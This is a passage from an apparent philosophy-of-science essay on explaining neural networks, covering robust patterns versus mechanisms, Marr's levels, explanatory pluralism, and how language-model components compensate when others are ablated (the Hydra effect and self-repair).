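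This standard is hard to meet for claims about neural networks. Finding that ten networks with different weights behave alike would show that a pattern is widespread, but it would not explain why the differences in their weights had no effect.

### Starting from behaviour

Some AI researchers want to describe what models do before looking for the parts responsible. In *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*, Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023) imagine that a company releases the "Newformer", a model that beats transformers on most benchmarks but has no attention heads. Nobody can afford to train another, and scaled-down versions behave differently. Much of what researchers know about attention heads would be useless for understanding it. They could still check whether the new model shares transformers' behaviours, such as repeating phrases more often than its training text does.

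A milder version of this has already happened. Earlier language models were often recurrent networks, which process text in order and use gates to control what they keep. Researchers had learned to visualise those gates, but transformers don't have them. Holtzman and colleagues note that the field moved on to transformers without fully explaining how the older models worked.

They also argue that knowing a model's behaviour helps researchers find its components. Researchers noticed that transformers could copy from their input, which led them to attention heads that copy, and then to induction heads, which continue more abstract patterns. Studying a model's internals first can mislead researchers. Several teams found that the vectors representing words in large language models were spread unevenly across directions, decided this was a defect and tried to correct it. Later work suggests that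 the unevenness may be harmless and may even help.

Holtzman and colleagues define a behaviour B as a rule that takes an input and predicts some feature of the output, such as whether the model M will get stuck repeating itself. They look for the rule that minimises

$$|C(B)| + \alpha\,H(M \mid B)$$

Here |C(B)| is the number of bits needed to state the rule, and H(M | B) is the average number of bits still needed to specify an output once the rule's prediction is known. The weight α can be larger when there are many outputs to account for. This measure is close to Dennett's pattern plus exceptions. A yes-or-no prediction can save at most one bit per output, so a rule that takes 500 bits to state is worth having only if α is above 500. Without a penalty for length, the best predictor of a deterministic model would be a copy of the model, which would explain nothing.

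A behaviour in this sense counts as an explanation by robust pattern only if it comes with an account of why it persists when the weights or the architecture change. Without that account, the rule that a model repeats itself after certain prompts may only describe what needs explaining, as "opium makes people sleepy" does.

Holtzman and Tan (2025) argue in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* that prompting should count as behavioural science. They distinguish prompt science from prompt engineering, the search for the wording that works best on a particular task. Prompt science makes falsifiable claims, such as that adding "let's think step by step" improves a model's accuracy on mathematics. By varying prompts, without looking inside the model, researchers also found that an early GPT-4 could decode a simple cipher that shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, but had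 trouble encoding text with it.

Holtzman and Tan say that prompting has revealed abilities nobody was looking for, while interpretability has mostly confirmed existing hypotheses. That is somewhat unfair to the work on GPT-2 small, where researchers used the circuit to predict a new kind of error. But Holtzman and Tan see the two approaches as complementary. Prompting can show that an ability is fragile, as with the cipher, without showing why.

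Some AI safety researchers have a more practical worry about explanations that depend on one architecture. If the evidence that a model is safe consists of facts about its components, it may no longer apply once developers change the design. Researchers could instead rely on principles meant to hold for any intelligent system, such as those of decision theory or game theory, but very general principles leave out details that matter in practice. For example, the average time that quicksort and mergesort each take to sort a list of length n grows in proportion to n log n. But quicksort is often faster on a real computer because it makes better use of the small, fast memory near the processor.

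One proposed compromise is to state an insight about safety informally and have AI systems work out a precise version for each new architecture. This is speculative, and it assumes AI systems good enough at mathematics to write the definitions as well as the proofs.

### Linguistic structure as a real pattern

Grammar is a useful test of these ideas because linguists had detailed theories of it long before language models could write fluently. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, call linguistic structure a real pattern in Dennett's sense. They consider it equally real whether people are born with it or a general-purpose learner picks it up from examples.

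Some of the evidence comes from verb agreement across a distracting noun, as in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". A model given only the three words before the verb couldn't solve this, because they don't include "keys". GPT-2 ranked the correct verb above the incorrect one in all but a few of the test sentences. People produce the right form about 85% of the time on such sentences. So "the verb agrees with its subject" is a short and fairly accurate description of what both GPT-2 and people do, whatever happens inside them.

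*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with commentaries. In one of them, *The language of real patterns*, Nefdt and Ladyman express doubts about how the idea applies to language. In the Game of Life, simple low-level rules produce complicated high-level patterns, whereas linguistic theory seems to be a simple high-level description of something messy. They also question whether the pattern is in the language or in the head.

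In their reply, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) say that belief is a better comparison than the Game of Life. The brain is complicated, yet talk of beliefs predicts behaviour well. People also believe things they have never thought about, for example that the moon isn't made of cheese, so there may be nothing in the head that consistently corresponds to a belief. This seems a fair answer by Dennett's criterion, which requires a shorter description but not a simple underlying process. How much grammatical theory shortens the description of a given model's behaviour is still an empirical question.

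In *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, Ladyman and Nefdt count language models as good scientific models of some aspects of human language, to the extent that they capture its modal structure. Modal structure is roughly what is possible or necessary in a language, as well as what people happen to say.

In his commentary, Raphaël Millière is sympathetic to the idea of real patterns, but he suspects that Futrell and Mahowald underrate mechanistic interpretability. He expects it to reveal which algorithms models use for linguistic tasks. Futrell and Mahowald welcome the research but doubt that the answers will be so clear-cut. They note that networks spread their computations over many parts, and that an overly flexible interpretability method can find structure that isn't there. They still think such work can help, and they reject the pessimism of writers such as Hendrycks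 and Hiscott about whether very large models can be explained at all.

Millière's point matters for what a real pattern can explain. Two models might both obey subject-verb agreement but use different algorithms, which could make them behave differently on unusual sentences. The grammatical rule would then summarise their shared successes, but someone would have to look inside the models to predict where their behaviour differs.

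### Whether a model must map onto parts

The main objection to explanation by robust pattern comes from David Kaplan and Carl Craver's *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (2011). They require the variables of an explanatory model to correspond to the parts, activities or organisation of the mechanism responsible for the phenomenon, and the mathematical relations between those variables to correspond to causal relations in the mechanism. A model can simplify or leave things out, but without this correspondence it only describes or predicts.

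They apply this to a well-known model of finger movements. If you wag both index fingers from side to side in parallel, like windscreen wipers, and gradually speed up, they will suddenly switch to mirror-image movement. Let φ be how far one finger is ahead of the other in its cycle, with φ = 0 for mirror-image movement and φ = π for parallel movement. The model is

$$\frac{d\varphi}{dt} = -a\sin\varphi - 2b\sin 2\varphi$$

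The ratio b/a falls as the fingers speed up. Parallel movement is stable while the ratio is above 1/4, and below that only mirror-image movement is stable, which accounts for the sudden switch. Kaplan and Craver accept that the equation predicts the behaviour but deny that it explains the behaviour, because it doesn't identify anything in the nervous system that corresponds to a and b. The same objection would apply to a rule of grammar offered as an explanation of a language model's output.

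Mazviita Chirimuuta disagrees in *Minimal Models and Canonical Neural Computations* (2014). Her example is normalisation, in which a neuron's response is divided by the combined activity of a group of neurons. In a common version,

$$R_i = \frac{D_i^{\,n}}{\sigma^n + \sum_k D_k^{\,n}}$$

where Dᵢ is the input driving neuron i, the sum covers the whole group, and σ and n are constants. Neuroscientists have found this computation in different senses and species, and different biological mechanisms may carry it out. Chirimuuta argues that one can explain why it is so common by showing how it helps neurons to encode information efficiently. Describing the mechanism in one animal wouldn't answer that question.

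Her example shows that some good explanations don't describe how a mechanism works. It may not avoid the mapping requirement altogether, because R and D correspond to the responses and inputs of real neurons. Chirimuuta also took Kaplan and Craver to imply that adding detail always improves an explanation. They later denied this in *Are More Details Better?* (2020), which asks only for details relevant to the behaviour. A mechanist can therefore accept a very abstract explanation as long as it describes the causes.

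Lauren Ross's case, in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience* (2015), is harder to fit into their account. Some neurons, called class I, begin firing very slowly once their input passes a threshold and fire faster as the input grows. They do this despite having different ion channels. Mathematicians have shown that detailed models of such neurons all reduce, near the threshold, to one simple model:

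$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = 1 - \cos\theta + (1 + \cos\theta)\,I$$

Here θ is the neuron's position in its firing cycle and I is how far the input exceeds the threshold, in suitable units. When I is positive, the neuron fires repeatedly at a rate proportional to √I, so the rate rises smoothly from zero. Ross argues that the reduction explains why such different neurons behave alike, because it shows that the differences between their channels stop mattering near the threshold. A description of any one neuron's channels would not explain that. This is the kind of explanation Batterman and Rice have in mind.

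Kaplan and Craver could reasonably reply that the mathematicians started from detailed models, whose variables do correspond to ion channels and currents. Although those models explain how each neuron fires, the simple model isn't redundant, because it explains why neurons with different channels fire in the same way.

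## The case for using several levels at once

Someone who accepts both the detailed models and the simple model of class I neurons may conclude that we don't have to choose between components and robust patterns, or that the choice depends on the question. People who take this position usually talk about "levels", a word with several meanings.

### Marr's levels

The vision scientist David Marr illustrated his idea of levels with bird flight, an example retold in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025). One explanation of flight describes the aerodynamics of how wings generate lift, and another describes how feathers, muscles and bones work together. Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for a system that processes information, which can be illustrated with GPT-2 small's completion of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

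| Level | Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What does the system compute, and why? | The name of the person receiving the drink, because that name usually comes next in such sentences |
| Algorithmic | What representations and steps does it use? | Find the names, discard any that appear twice, and output the one that remains |
| Implementational | What carries out the steps? | Some attention heads detect the repeated name, and others copy the remaining one |

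An explanation at one level is compatible with several explanations at the others. Different heads could carry out the same algorithm, and a different algorithm, such as finding the subject of "gave" and excluding that name, would usually produce the same output. *Whither symbols* applies this to human thought. A system of symbolic rules may correctly describe the problem people are solving, even if the mechanism in their brains is more like a neural network and only approximates the rules.

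The levels still constrain one another. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) point out that implementation details limit which functions and algorithms are possible. A transformer with 12 layers, for instance, can't carry out hundreds of steps one after another before producing its next token.

McClamrock (1991), in *Marr's Three Levels*, called the three-way division promising but misleading. One source of confusion is that "level" often refers to wholes and their parts, which isn't what Marr meant. The algorithm isn't part of the computation the way a piston is part of an engine.

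### Mechanisms within mechanisms

Craver (2015), in *Levels*, is concerned with wholes and parts. In his account, one activity is at a lower level than another only if it is a part of that activity and contributes to it. He gives the example of learning to run through a maze:

1. The animal learns the route.
2. Its hippocampus, a region of the brain, forms a map of the maze.
3. Synapses between cells in the hippocampus grow stronger, a process called long-term potentiation (LTP).
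4. Proteins at those synapses, called NMDA receptors, open and contribute to LTP.

Each activity helps explain the one before it, and the list could continue down to the chemistry of the receptors. These levels apply only within one mechanism. *Levels of Organization* gives the example of a brain and a glacier, which each have their own hierarchy, so it makes little sense to ask which is at the higher level. Similarly, an attention head, though bigger than an MLP neuron, would be at a higher level only if the neuron's activity were part of what the head does.

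Craver also distinguishes mechanisms from mere sums. If someone rearranged the cells of a hippocampus into a bust, it would weigh the same but could no longer process information. Similarly, the number of cars on a road is a sum, but a traffic jam depends on each driver reacting to the car ahead. A mechanism includes the organisation of its parts as well as the parts themselves, so a robust pattern can be a mechanism's organisation.

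Levy and Bechtel (2013), in *Abstraction and the Organization of Mechanisms*, argue that some successful explanations leave out the specifics of the parts and describe only how they are connected. Their example is research on network motifs, which are small wiring patterns that recur in biological networks. In one motif, the coherent feedforward loop, gene X switches on gene Y, and gene Z needs both X and Y. When X comes on, Z has to wait for Y's protein to build up. If the cell makes this protein at a constant rate and loses a fraction α of it per unit of time, its level approaches a maximum M as M(1 − e^(−αt)). Z comes on when the level reaches a threshold K, after a delay of

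$$T = \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{1}{1-K/M}$$

If K is half of M, the delay is one half-life of the protein. Z switches off as soon as X does, so the circuit ignores brief signals. Any genes connected this way would behave similarly, and a biologist can explain the delay without naming them.

The explanation has to include both the wiring diagram and how Z combines its inputs, which is a fact about a component. If either X or Y alone could activate Z, then with the same wiring Z would start immediately, and the delay would come when X switched off.

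This kind of explanation can meet Kaplan and Craver's mapping requirement, because X, Y, Z and their connections correspond to real things in the cell. People who favour mechanisms and those who favour patterns have little left to disagree about in such cases.

### Whether there is one correct decomposition

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, apply this view of levels to AI. They argue that no level is uniquely mechanistic, and that researchers shouldn't assume a network has one true decomposition. They also think this answers critics who call mechanistic interpretability reductionist, since studying mechanisms doesn't require treating the smallest ones as the most important or the most real.

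One of their examples is feature splitting. A sparse autoencoder may find a few broad features or many narrow ones, depending on the settings researchers choose. For example, it might find one feature for famous buildings, or separate features for Italian and French ones. Researchers often see this as a sign that they haven't found the real features. Williams and colleagues reply that both sets could be useful. The broad feature might be better for predicting when a model will discuss architecture, and the narrow ones for changing its answers about Rome.

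Using several levels at once is a form of explanatory pluralism, the view that understanding a system often takes several models that divide it up differently and serve different aims. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. The best decomposition for controlling a model's outputs may not be the best for detecting deception.

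They also want researchers to use behaviour more when looking for mechanisms, because errors in unusual cases can reveal which algorithm a model uses. For example, the two algorithms for the Mary and John sentence should respond differently if an extra sentence about Mary is added. Discarding repeated names would fail because both names are now repeated, but excluding the subject of "gave" would still work. Wang and colleagues found more errors on such prompts, which favours the first algorithm, though GPT-2 small still got most of the answers right.

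People could use pluralism as an excuse to keep a bad decomposition. Suppose a feature seems to represent only Italian buildings, but suppressing it also changes the model's answers about French ones. Calling the feature "useful for some purposes" would hide the false prediction that suppressing it affects only answers about Italian buildings. Applying Williams and colleagues' standard would reveal the mistake, provided someone runs the experiment.

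### Choosing a level by experiment

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to choose among levels. Researchers often start with a favourite unit, such as the neuron or the circuit, and assume it is the level that matters if their method finds something interesting there. Hu and colleagues want them to treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis and test it against adjacent levels. For example, a researcher who finds a selective neuron should check whether the surrounding population can do the same job without it, and one who finds a pattern across a population should check whether a few neurons are enough.

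The evidence Hu and colleagues cite doesn't consistently favour one level. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still decode task information from a population of neurons after excluding the individually selective ones. In artificial networks, however, researchers have found interpretable single units and changed the network's behaviour by manipulating them. The brain result is weaker evidence about the right unit of explanation because, as Hu and colleagues stress, a system may not use all the information that a researcher can decode from it.

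Once researchers have some idea of how the parts work together, they should vary the conditions, look for what stays the same, and then reconsider the unit they started with. If the parts of a circuit change during training while its algorithm stays the same, the algorithm may be the better unit. The search may also support the original choice, or show that several levels capture different parts of the mechanism.

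For the prompt "The Colosseum is in", the procedure could go like this:

1. Specify the behaviour. Suppose it is preferring "Rome" to "Paris" after this prompt and its paraphrases. A head that matters for only one wording can't then be the whole explanation.
2. Propose a unit, such as an attention head that carries the landmark's city to the last word.
3. Test a smaller unit by patching a single direction in the head's output. If this changes the answer as much as patching the whole output, the direction is the better unit.
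4. Test a larger unit by ablating the head. If the model still answers "Rome", look for a subspace of the residual stream that carries the city, and patch that.
5. Repeat the tests with other landmarks and at other points in training. If different heads matter each time but patching the subspace always changes the city, switch to the subspace. If the same head matters every time, keep the head.

Hu and colleagues support their principles with earlier studies and don't test the whole procedure on a new case. The search for invariants also needs a limit, because vaguer descriptions remain true under more changes. "Something in the model represents the city" is probably true of every model that answers correctly, but it doesn't help predict the result of an ablation. The subspace would be worth adopting as an explanation only if patching it had a specific and predictable effect.

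### Laws of training and accounts of mechanisms

Some researchers also expect different kinds of explanation to help one another. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) predicts a mathematical theory of training, which it calls learning mechanics. The theory would mostly describe large-scale quantities, much as physicists describe a gas by its temperature and pressure.

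One existing result concerns the learning rate η, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. In the usual set-up, wider networks need a lower learning rate. Theorists write it as

$$\eta = \eta_0 \cdot (\text{width})^c$$

and work out how the exponent c, and similar exponents for other settings, must be chosen to keep training well behaved as the width grows. The best η₀ then stays nearly constant, so developers can find it on a small network and reuse it on a large one. They don't need to know anything about either network's circuits.

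Simon and colleagues think learning mechanics could put interpretability on firmer foundations. A theory of training might show when the assumptions behind sparse autoencoders hold and why particular mechanisms form. Interpretability also gives theorists specific phenomena to explain. For example, the discovery of induction heads has prompted mathematical work on how they develop.

So far, there is more evidence that interpretability helps theorists than that theory helps interpretability. Simon and colleagues present the latter largely as an opportunity. They also concede that learning mechanics alone will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning.

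Simon and colleagues call learning mechanics the physics of deep learning and interpretability its biology, and they add a psychology that studies a model's abilities, personality and goals. They compare these roughly to Marr's implementational, algorithmic and computational levels, but Holtzman and Tan associate interpretability with the implementational level. The research on GPT-2 small arguably belongs at both the implementational and algorithmic levels, since it identified particular heads and also gave evidence about the algorithm. Learning mechanics also fits awkwardly, because Simon and colleagues put it at the lowest level even though it mostly deals with averages over many parts.

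### When the disagreement is real

A critic might say that pluralism avoids the question, because there is nothing left to dispute if every account is right for some purpose. Whether this is fair depends on what the accounts predict. Let A and B be two accounts of an effect E, and let I be the set of interventions under consideration. The dispute is verbal if

$$P_A(E \mid \mathrm{do}(i)) = P_B(E \mid \mathrm{do}(i)) \quad \text{for every } i \text{ in } I$$

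and real if the probabilities differ for at least one i. If the dispute is real, at least one account is wrong about something, and saying that both are useful doesn't settle it.

A dispute that looks verbal may become real when someone thinks of a new intervention, such as showing Yablo's pigeon a crimson card.

Two neuroscientists would be having a verbal dispute if one said that the opening of NMDA receptors causes LTP and the other said that it is part of LTP. Craver explains that people use "LTP" both for the whole process, which starts with rapid stimulation of a cell, and for the strengthened synapse at the end. The opening of the receptors is part of the process and a cause of the strengthened synapse. Both neuroscientists could expect the synapse to strengthen if an experimenter opened the receptors directly, without the earlier stages, and each can translate the other's claim into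 their own terms.

Two people can also agree on every prediction but disagree about which experiments to do first. Pluralists have a strong case here, because the best order depends on what each person wants to achieve.

Hu and colleagues describe a case in which the accounts made different predictions. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neural activity in a motor area on each side of its brain predicts the movement. Each side might sustain this activity by itself, the two sides might hold redundant copies, or each might depend on the other. Nuo Li and colleagues (2016) briefly silenced one side, and its activity recovered quickly once the silencing stopped. When they silenced both sides, the activity didn't recover before the waiting period ended.

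The results supported two partly redundant modules, either of which can maintain the activity and help restore it in the other. If a silenced side could rebuild its activity alone, it should also have recovered after both were silenced. Silencing one side should have disrupted both, leaving neither able to restore the plan, if each constantly needed the other. This explanation involves both components and a robust pattern, and it predicts specifically what happens when one component fails.

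## When other parts compensate for a removed component

If Li and colleagues had silenced only one side of the motor area and watched only how the mouse moved, they might have concluded that this side played no part in the movement. Researchers could make the same mistake with language models, because removing one component can change what the others do.

### Direct and total effects

A component's direct effect is its own contribution to the answer. Its total effect is how much the answer changes when someone removes the component and lets the rest of the network respond.

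Suppose component A adds 3 to the score of "Rome" and a later component, B, adds 1, so the score is 4. When a researcher removes A, B's contribution rises to 3.1. A's direct effect is 3, but its total effect is only 4 − 3.1 = 0.9. The share of the loss that B makes up is

$$\frac{\text{direct effect} - \text{total effect}}{\text{direct effect}} = \frac{3 - 0.9}{3} = 70\%$$

Removing B instead would lower the score by 1, because nothing comes after B to compensate. A researcher who ranked components by total effect would therefore put B above A, although A contributed three times as much in the normal run.

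Researchers measure a component's direct effect by removing it while holding everything after it at its normal output. This measure is also incomplete, because it excludes effects that pass through later components. A component in an early layer may add nothing directly to the score for "Rome" but still supply information that later layers depend on, so its direct effect is close to zero and its total effect is large.

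### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured both effects in a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For each prompt, they replaced the output of every attention and MLP layer, one at a time, with that layer's output on other prompts, and recorded how much the score of the model's top answer changed each time.

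"The Hydra Effect" reports that, for most layers and prompts, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than its direct effect. The researchers had expected the total effect to be at least as large, since removing a layer might also disrupt the layers that depend on it. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. The effect is named after the Hydra, a mythical monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off.

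Late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also compensated by lowering it less once the attention layer promoting that answer was removed. At the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score, as in the invented case above. By layer 23 of 32, nearly all of the response came from the MLPs.

Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small and suspected that they came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. But McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation in a DeepMind model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general cause. They conjecture that ordinary training may sometimes break components by accident, which would favor networks that have backups.

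### Single heads on ordinary text

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads rather than whole layers, and tested several families of models on up to a million tokens of general text rather than only factual prompts. They concentrated on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. For many heads in later layers, the total effect of removal was smaller than the direct effect, which indicates that other components compensated. This compensation was rarely complete, though removing a head sometimes improved the prediction. It also varied so much from token to token that they doubted it had a single explanation.

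Part of the compensation came from a step that analysts often ignore. Before computing its scores, a transformer divides the residual stream by a factor S that grows with the stream's overall size. Removing a head that agrees with the other components makes the stream smaller, so the network divides by a smaller factor, S′, and everything that remains counts for more. The resulting change in the score is

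$$\Delta\text{score} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{score} - \frac{S}{S'}\,\text{DE}$$

where DE is the removed head's direct effect, if its replacement writes nothing towards the answer. Suppose the score is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the score falls by only 0.21. That is 58% compensation without any other head or neuron changing its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they had to cap extreme values to get this figure and consider it only a rough guide.

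Some neurons compensated in the same way as the late MLPs. If a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. For one head in Llama-7B, a single neuron out of the 11,008 in a layer often compensated for at least a tenth of the head's direct effect. Which neurons compensated depended on the prompt. For a head in a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16% of the tokens studied.

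Rushing and Nanda also speculate that many layers revise the same answer in turn, each correcting whatever errors remain. On this view, if one head doesn't copy a name, a later head that can copy it does so. The backup heads in GPT-2 small sometimes copy names in ordinary text even when no component has been removed, which supports the idea. But some heads, including induction heads, don't seem to have replacements, so the idea can't describe every task.

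### Compensation without damage

In the invented case, B wrote 1 when A wrote 3, and 3.1 when A wrote nothing. These values fit the rule B = 3.1 − 0.7A. They also fit a rule in which B writes 1 until A's output falls below some threshold, say 1, and then writes 3.1. Removing A can't distinguish the two rules, but turning A down to 1.5 can, because B would write 2.05 under the first rule and still write 1 under the second.

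Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, ran this kind of test on four models that were judging statements true or false. In each model they found one or two neurons that carried just over half of the verdict. They set these neurons to their normal values, to the values they have for the opposite statement, and to values in between, and measured the contributions of 81 later units (single neurons and other directions). For 68 of them, the contribution changed roughly along a straight line:

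$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

Here λ is 1 at the normal value, 0 halfway and −1 at the opposite value. Each unit r has a fixed slope γᵣ and an average contribution ownᵣ. The slope was negative for 52 units, so they contributed more to the verdict as the original signal weakened. Lines fitted at three settings predicted the results at two others, with a median error of 9% of each unit's range.

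These units compensate without detecting damage. They oppose the signal in normal runs too, and the opposition weakens along with the signal. Ahmad and colleagues could roughly predict from the model's weights alone which units would respond most. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test in the indirect-object circuit followed the same rule, all with negative slopes.

They also claim that this explains self-repair in general, but evidence from one task and one answer word doesn't establish that. They had also selected the 81 units because they write words related to truth or falsehood. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked. This doesn't refute the earlier estimate of around 30%, because the two figures are shares of different things, and swapping a neuron's value doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream as removing a head does.

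Parts of undamaged models often oppose each other. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vector each layer writes with the one the next layer writes, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven model families, the similarity between neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, so on average each layer partly cancelled what the previous one wrote. The pattern was absent at the start of training and developed gradually. GPT-2 doesn't show this pattern, so the pattern can't explain GPT-2's backup heads.

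*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compared removing blocks of a vision model with making random changes of the same size. How much the rest of the model compensated depended on what the removed block computed, so compensation does not seem to be a general reaction to disturbance.

### Sudden and lasting damage in brains

A brain can adjust to a loss over time, so the result of an experiment can depend on when researchers measure it. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) found that briefly silencing Nif, a region of the zebra finch's brain, badly degraded the bird's song. Yet birds with permanent damage to Nif recovered their song within days. Nif sends signals to HVC, a region that controls song, and the sudden loss of those signals disturbed HVC. After permanent damage to Nif, HVC recovered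 over the same few days as the song.

Silencing Nif made it look essential, although the bird could learn to do without it. Ablation in a language model tends to mislead in the other direction, by making a component that contributed a lot look unimportant. The result also depends on how the component is disturbed. In *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences*, brief light stimulation of Nif's fibres inside HVC had no measurable effect on the songs of four birds.

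A behaviour can recover even when the neural activity underneath it hasn't fully returned to normal. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers permanently muted many of the inhibitory neurons in HVC, a brain region in songbirds. The birds' songs were severely disrupted for 30 to 90 days and then became highly similar to the originals. Even then, single neurons in HVC fired less than normal while the birds rested in the dark. The song is a robust pattern in the stronger sense, since it survived damage to the parts that produced it.

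Nuo Li's mice recovered much faster, within the waiting period of a single trial. *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation* models such recoveries by assuming that the brain corrects only those errors that would affect the coming movement. The model fits results from mice preparing to lick left or right, where neural activity recovered along some directions in activity space and not others. On this account, the undamaged side restores a pattern across many neurons, though individual neurons may not return to their usual activity.

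Damaging two brain areas together can reveal effects that damaging only one does not. *Methods matter*, a guide to such experiments, describes two areas that can each trigger rapid eye movements. Animals that permanently lose one of these areas have only temporary trouble, but those that lose both have a lasting deficit.

### Whether compensation undermines causal inference

Many methods for inferring causes assume modularity, which means that an investigator can change one causal relationship in a system without changing the others. Boone explains this with a mousetrap. The hammer's starting position depends on the catch and the holding bar, and the force of its blow depends on that position and the strength of the spring. Leaving out small errors,

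$$\text{position} = a\cdot\text{catch} + b\cdot\text{bar}$$

$$\text{force} = c\cdot\text{position} + d\cdot\text{spring}$$

Someone who pulls the hammer back by hand overrides the first equation but doesn't change the second, so they can learn how position affects force. If pulling the hammer back also changed d, they couldn't separate the effect of the position from the effect of the spring.

The philosopher Sandra Mitchell argues that robust biological systems often break this assumption. Geneticists disable a gene to find out what it does, but she reports that up to 30% of these experiments produce little or no visible change. Sometimes a spare copy of the gene has taken over, which researchers can check by disabling the copy too. If there is still no change, Mitchell thinks the other genes may have reorganised and now interact differently. Researchers would then be learning about the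 new arrangement, not the normal one. She concludes that science needs new methods for studying such systems and a new account of causation.

Boone replies that removing a component may have had an effect that researchers missed. Mice without a receptor called MC5-R seemed normal until a team made them swim for an unrelated stress test and noticed that they stayed wet longer. One clinic examined more than 80 types of mice with disabled genes and found previously unknown abnormalities in 95% of them. The assumption that a system is modular encourages researchers to keep looking for such effects.

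He accepts that some systems do reorganise, but he separates the immediate effects of removing a part from the later ones. A spider that loses a leg walks badly at first, because its other legs still move as if there were eight. Feedback gradually changes how they move, and the spider walks well again. The initial trouble shows what the leg contributed, and the later adjustments are effects of losing it. So the spider can be robust without violating modularity.

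A transformer computing a single token has no such delay. Each layer runs once, in order, without feedback, and any compensation has already happened by the time the model outputs the token. Boone's argument from the time gap therefore doesn't apply to a single forward pass.

But we don't need that argument to defend modularity here, because the weights stay fixed. If B follows the rule B = 3.1 − 0.7A, it still does after someone removes A, and only its input changes. Boone's more general point, that the downstream effects of an intervention don't violate modularity, still applies. Researchers also have a substitute for the time gap. They can freeze the later components at their normal outputs to see the loss before anything compensates for it, much as a biologist might watch the spider in the first minutes.

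Mitchell's worry does apply to simplified descriptions of a network. If an analyst treats the score as a plain sum of contributions and leaves out the scaling factor S, removing A seems to change how much B's output counts, even though the full equations haven't changed. A circuit diagram that gives each head a fixed job has the same weakness.

When a model writes a long answer, each token becomes part of the input for the next, so the model could recover from an error over several sentences. Developers may also train a model further after removing a component. An experiment on one token can't measure how much performance either form of feedback would restore.

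### Finding the components that compensate

People who favour components can reply that some other part must be compensating, and that researchers can find it. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, returned to GPT-2 small and the Mary and John sentences. On their prompts, removing the three main name movers lowered Mary's lead only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

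The method measures the effect of ablating every other head twice, first in the intact model and then after removing the three name movers, and ranks the heads by how much the effect grows. A completely inactive backup can look exactly like an irrelevant head in the intact model, so no measurement of one head at a time in that model is guaranteed to find it. The new ranking placed a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads did similar damage but didn't pick out the backups, so the growth was specific to removing the name movers.

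Gong and colleagues then removed the name movers again and froze the eight highest-ranked heads at their normal outputs. Mary's lead fell by a further 0.90, compared with an average of 0.27 when they froze random heads, so the heads they had found accounted for much of the compensation. Their evidence from other kinds of heads is weaker. The ranking agreed with measured compensation in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only about 0.12. Researchers using the method must also already know which components to remove.

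Whether only a few parts compensate may depend on the model's size. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) compared six Pythia models on the same kind of sentence and estimated how much each compensates for losing heads with a combined direct effect of 0.5. The smallest, with 410 million parameters, compensated for the whole loss and slightly more, while the largest, with 12 billion, compensated for only about a quarter. Part of the reason is that the small model has heads that normally reduce the right name's lead by 1.1, so it can regain a lot when those heads reduce the lead less. In the large model, such heads reduce it by only 0.2.

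Backup heads still helped the 12-billion-parameter model. In another test, with somewhat more damage, freezing them increased the loss from 0.58 to 0.88. But it took 34 heads to account for 90% of the positive response in this model, compared with one in a 1-billion-parameter model. An accurate list of those heads can still leave out what makes them all respond. In the smallest model, the backups hardly reacted when Gupta and colleagues withheld the missing heads' output only from the backups. The change that triggers them probably reaches them through other components, so a full explanation would have to include those components too.

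## Different circuits for the same behaviour in one network

Many different subsets of a network's components might each reproduce the same behaviour. Someone who looks for backup heads assumes instead that there is one circuit and that a more careful search would complete it. Suppose a footbridge hangs from ten identical cables, and any six of them, but no fewer, can hold it up. An engineer looking for the smallest sufficient set of cables could give 210 different answers. None would explain well how the bridge stays up, because all ten cables share the load.

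### Counting every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for them to check every candidate circuit. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1.

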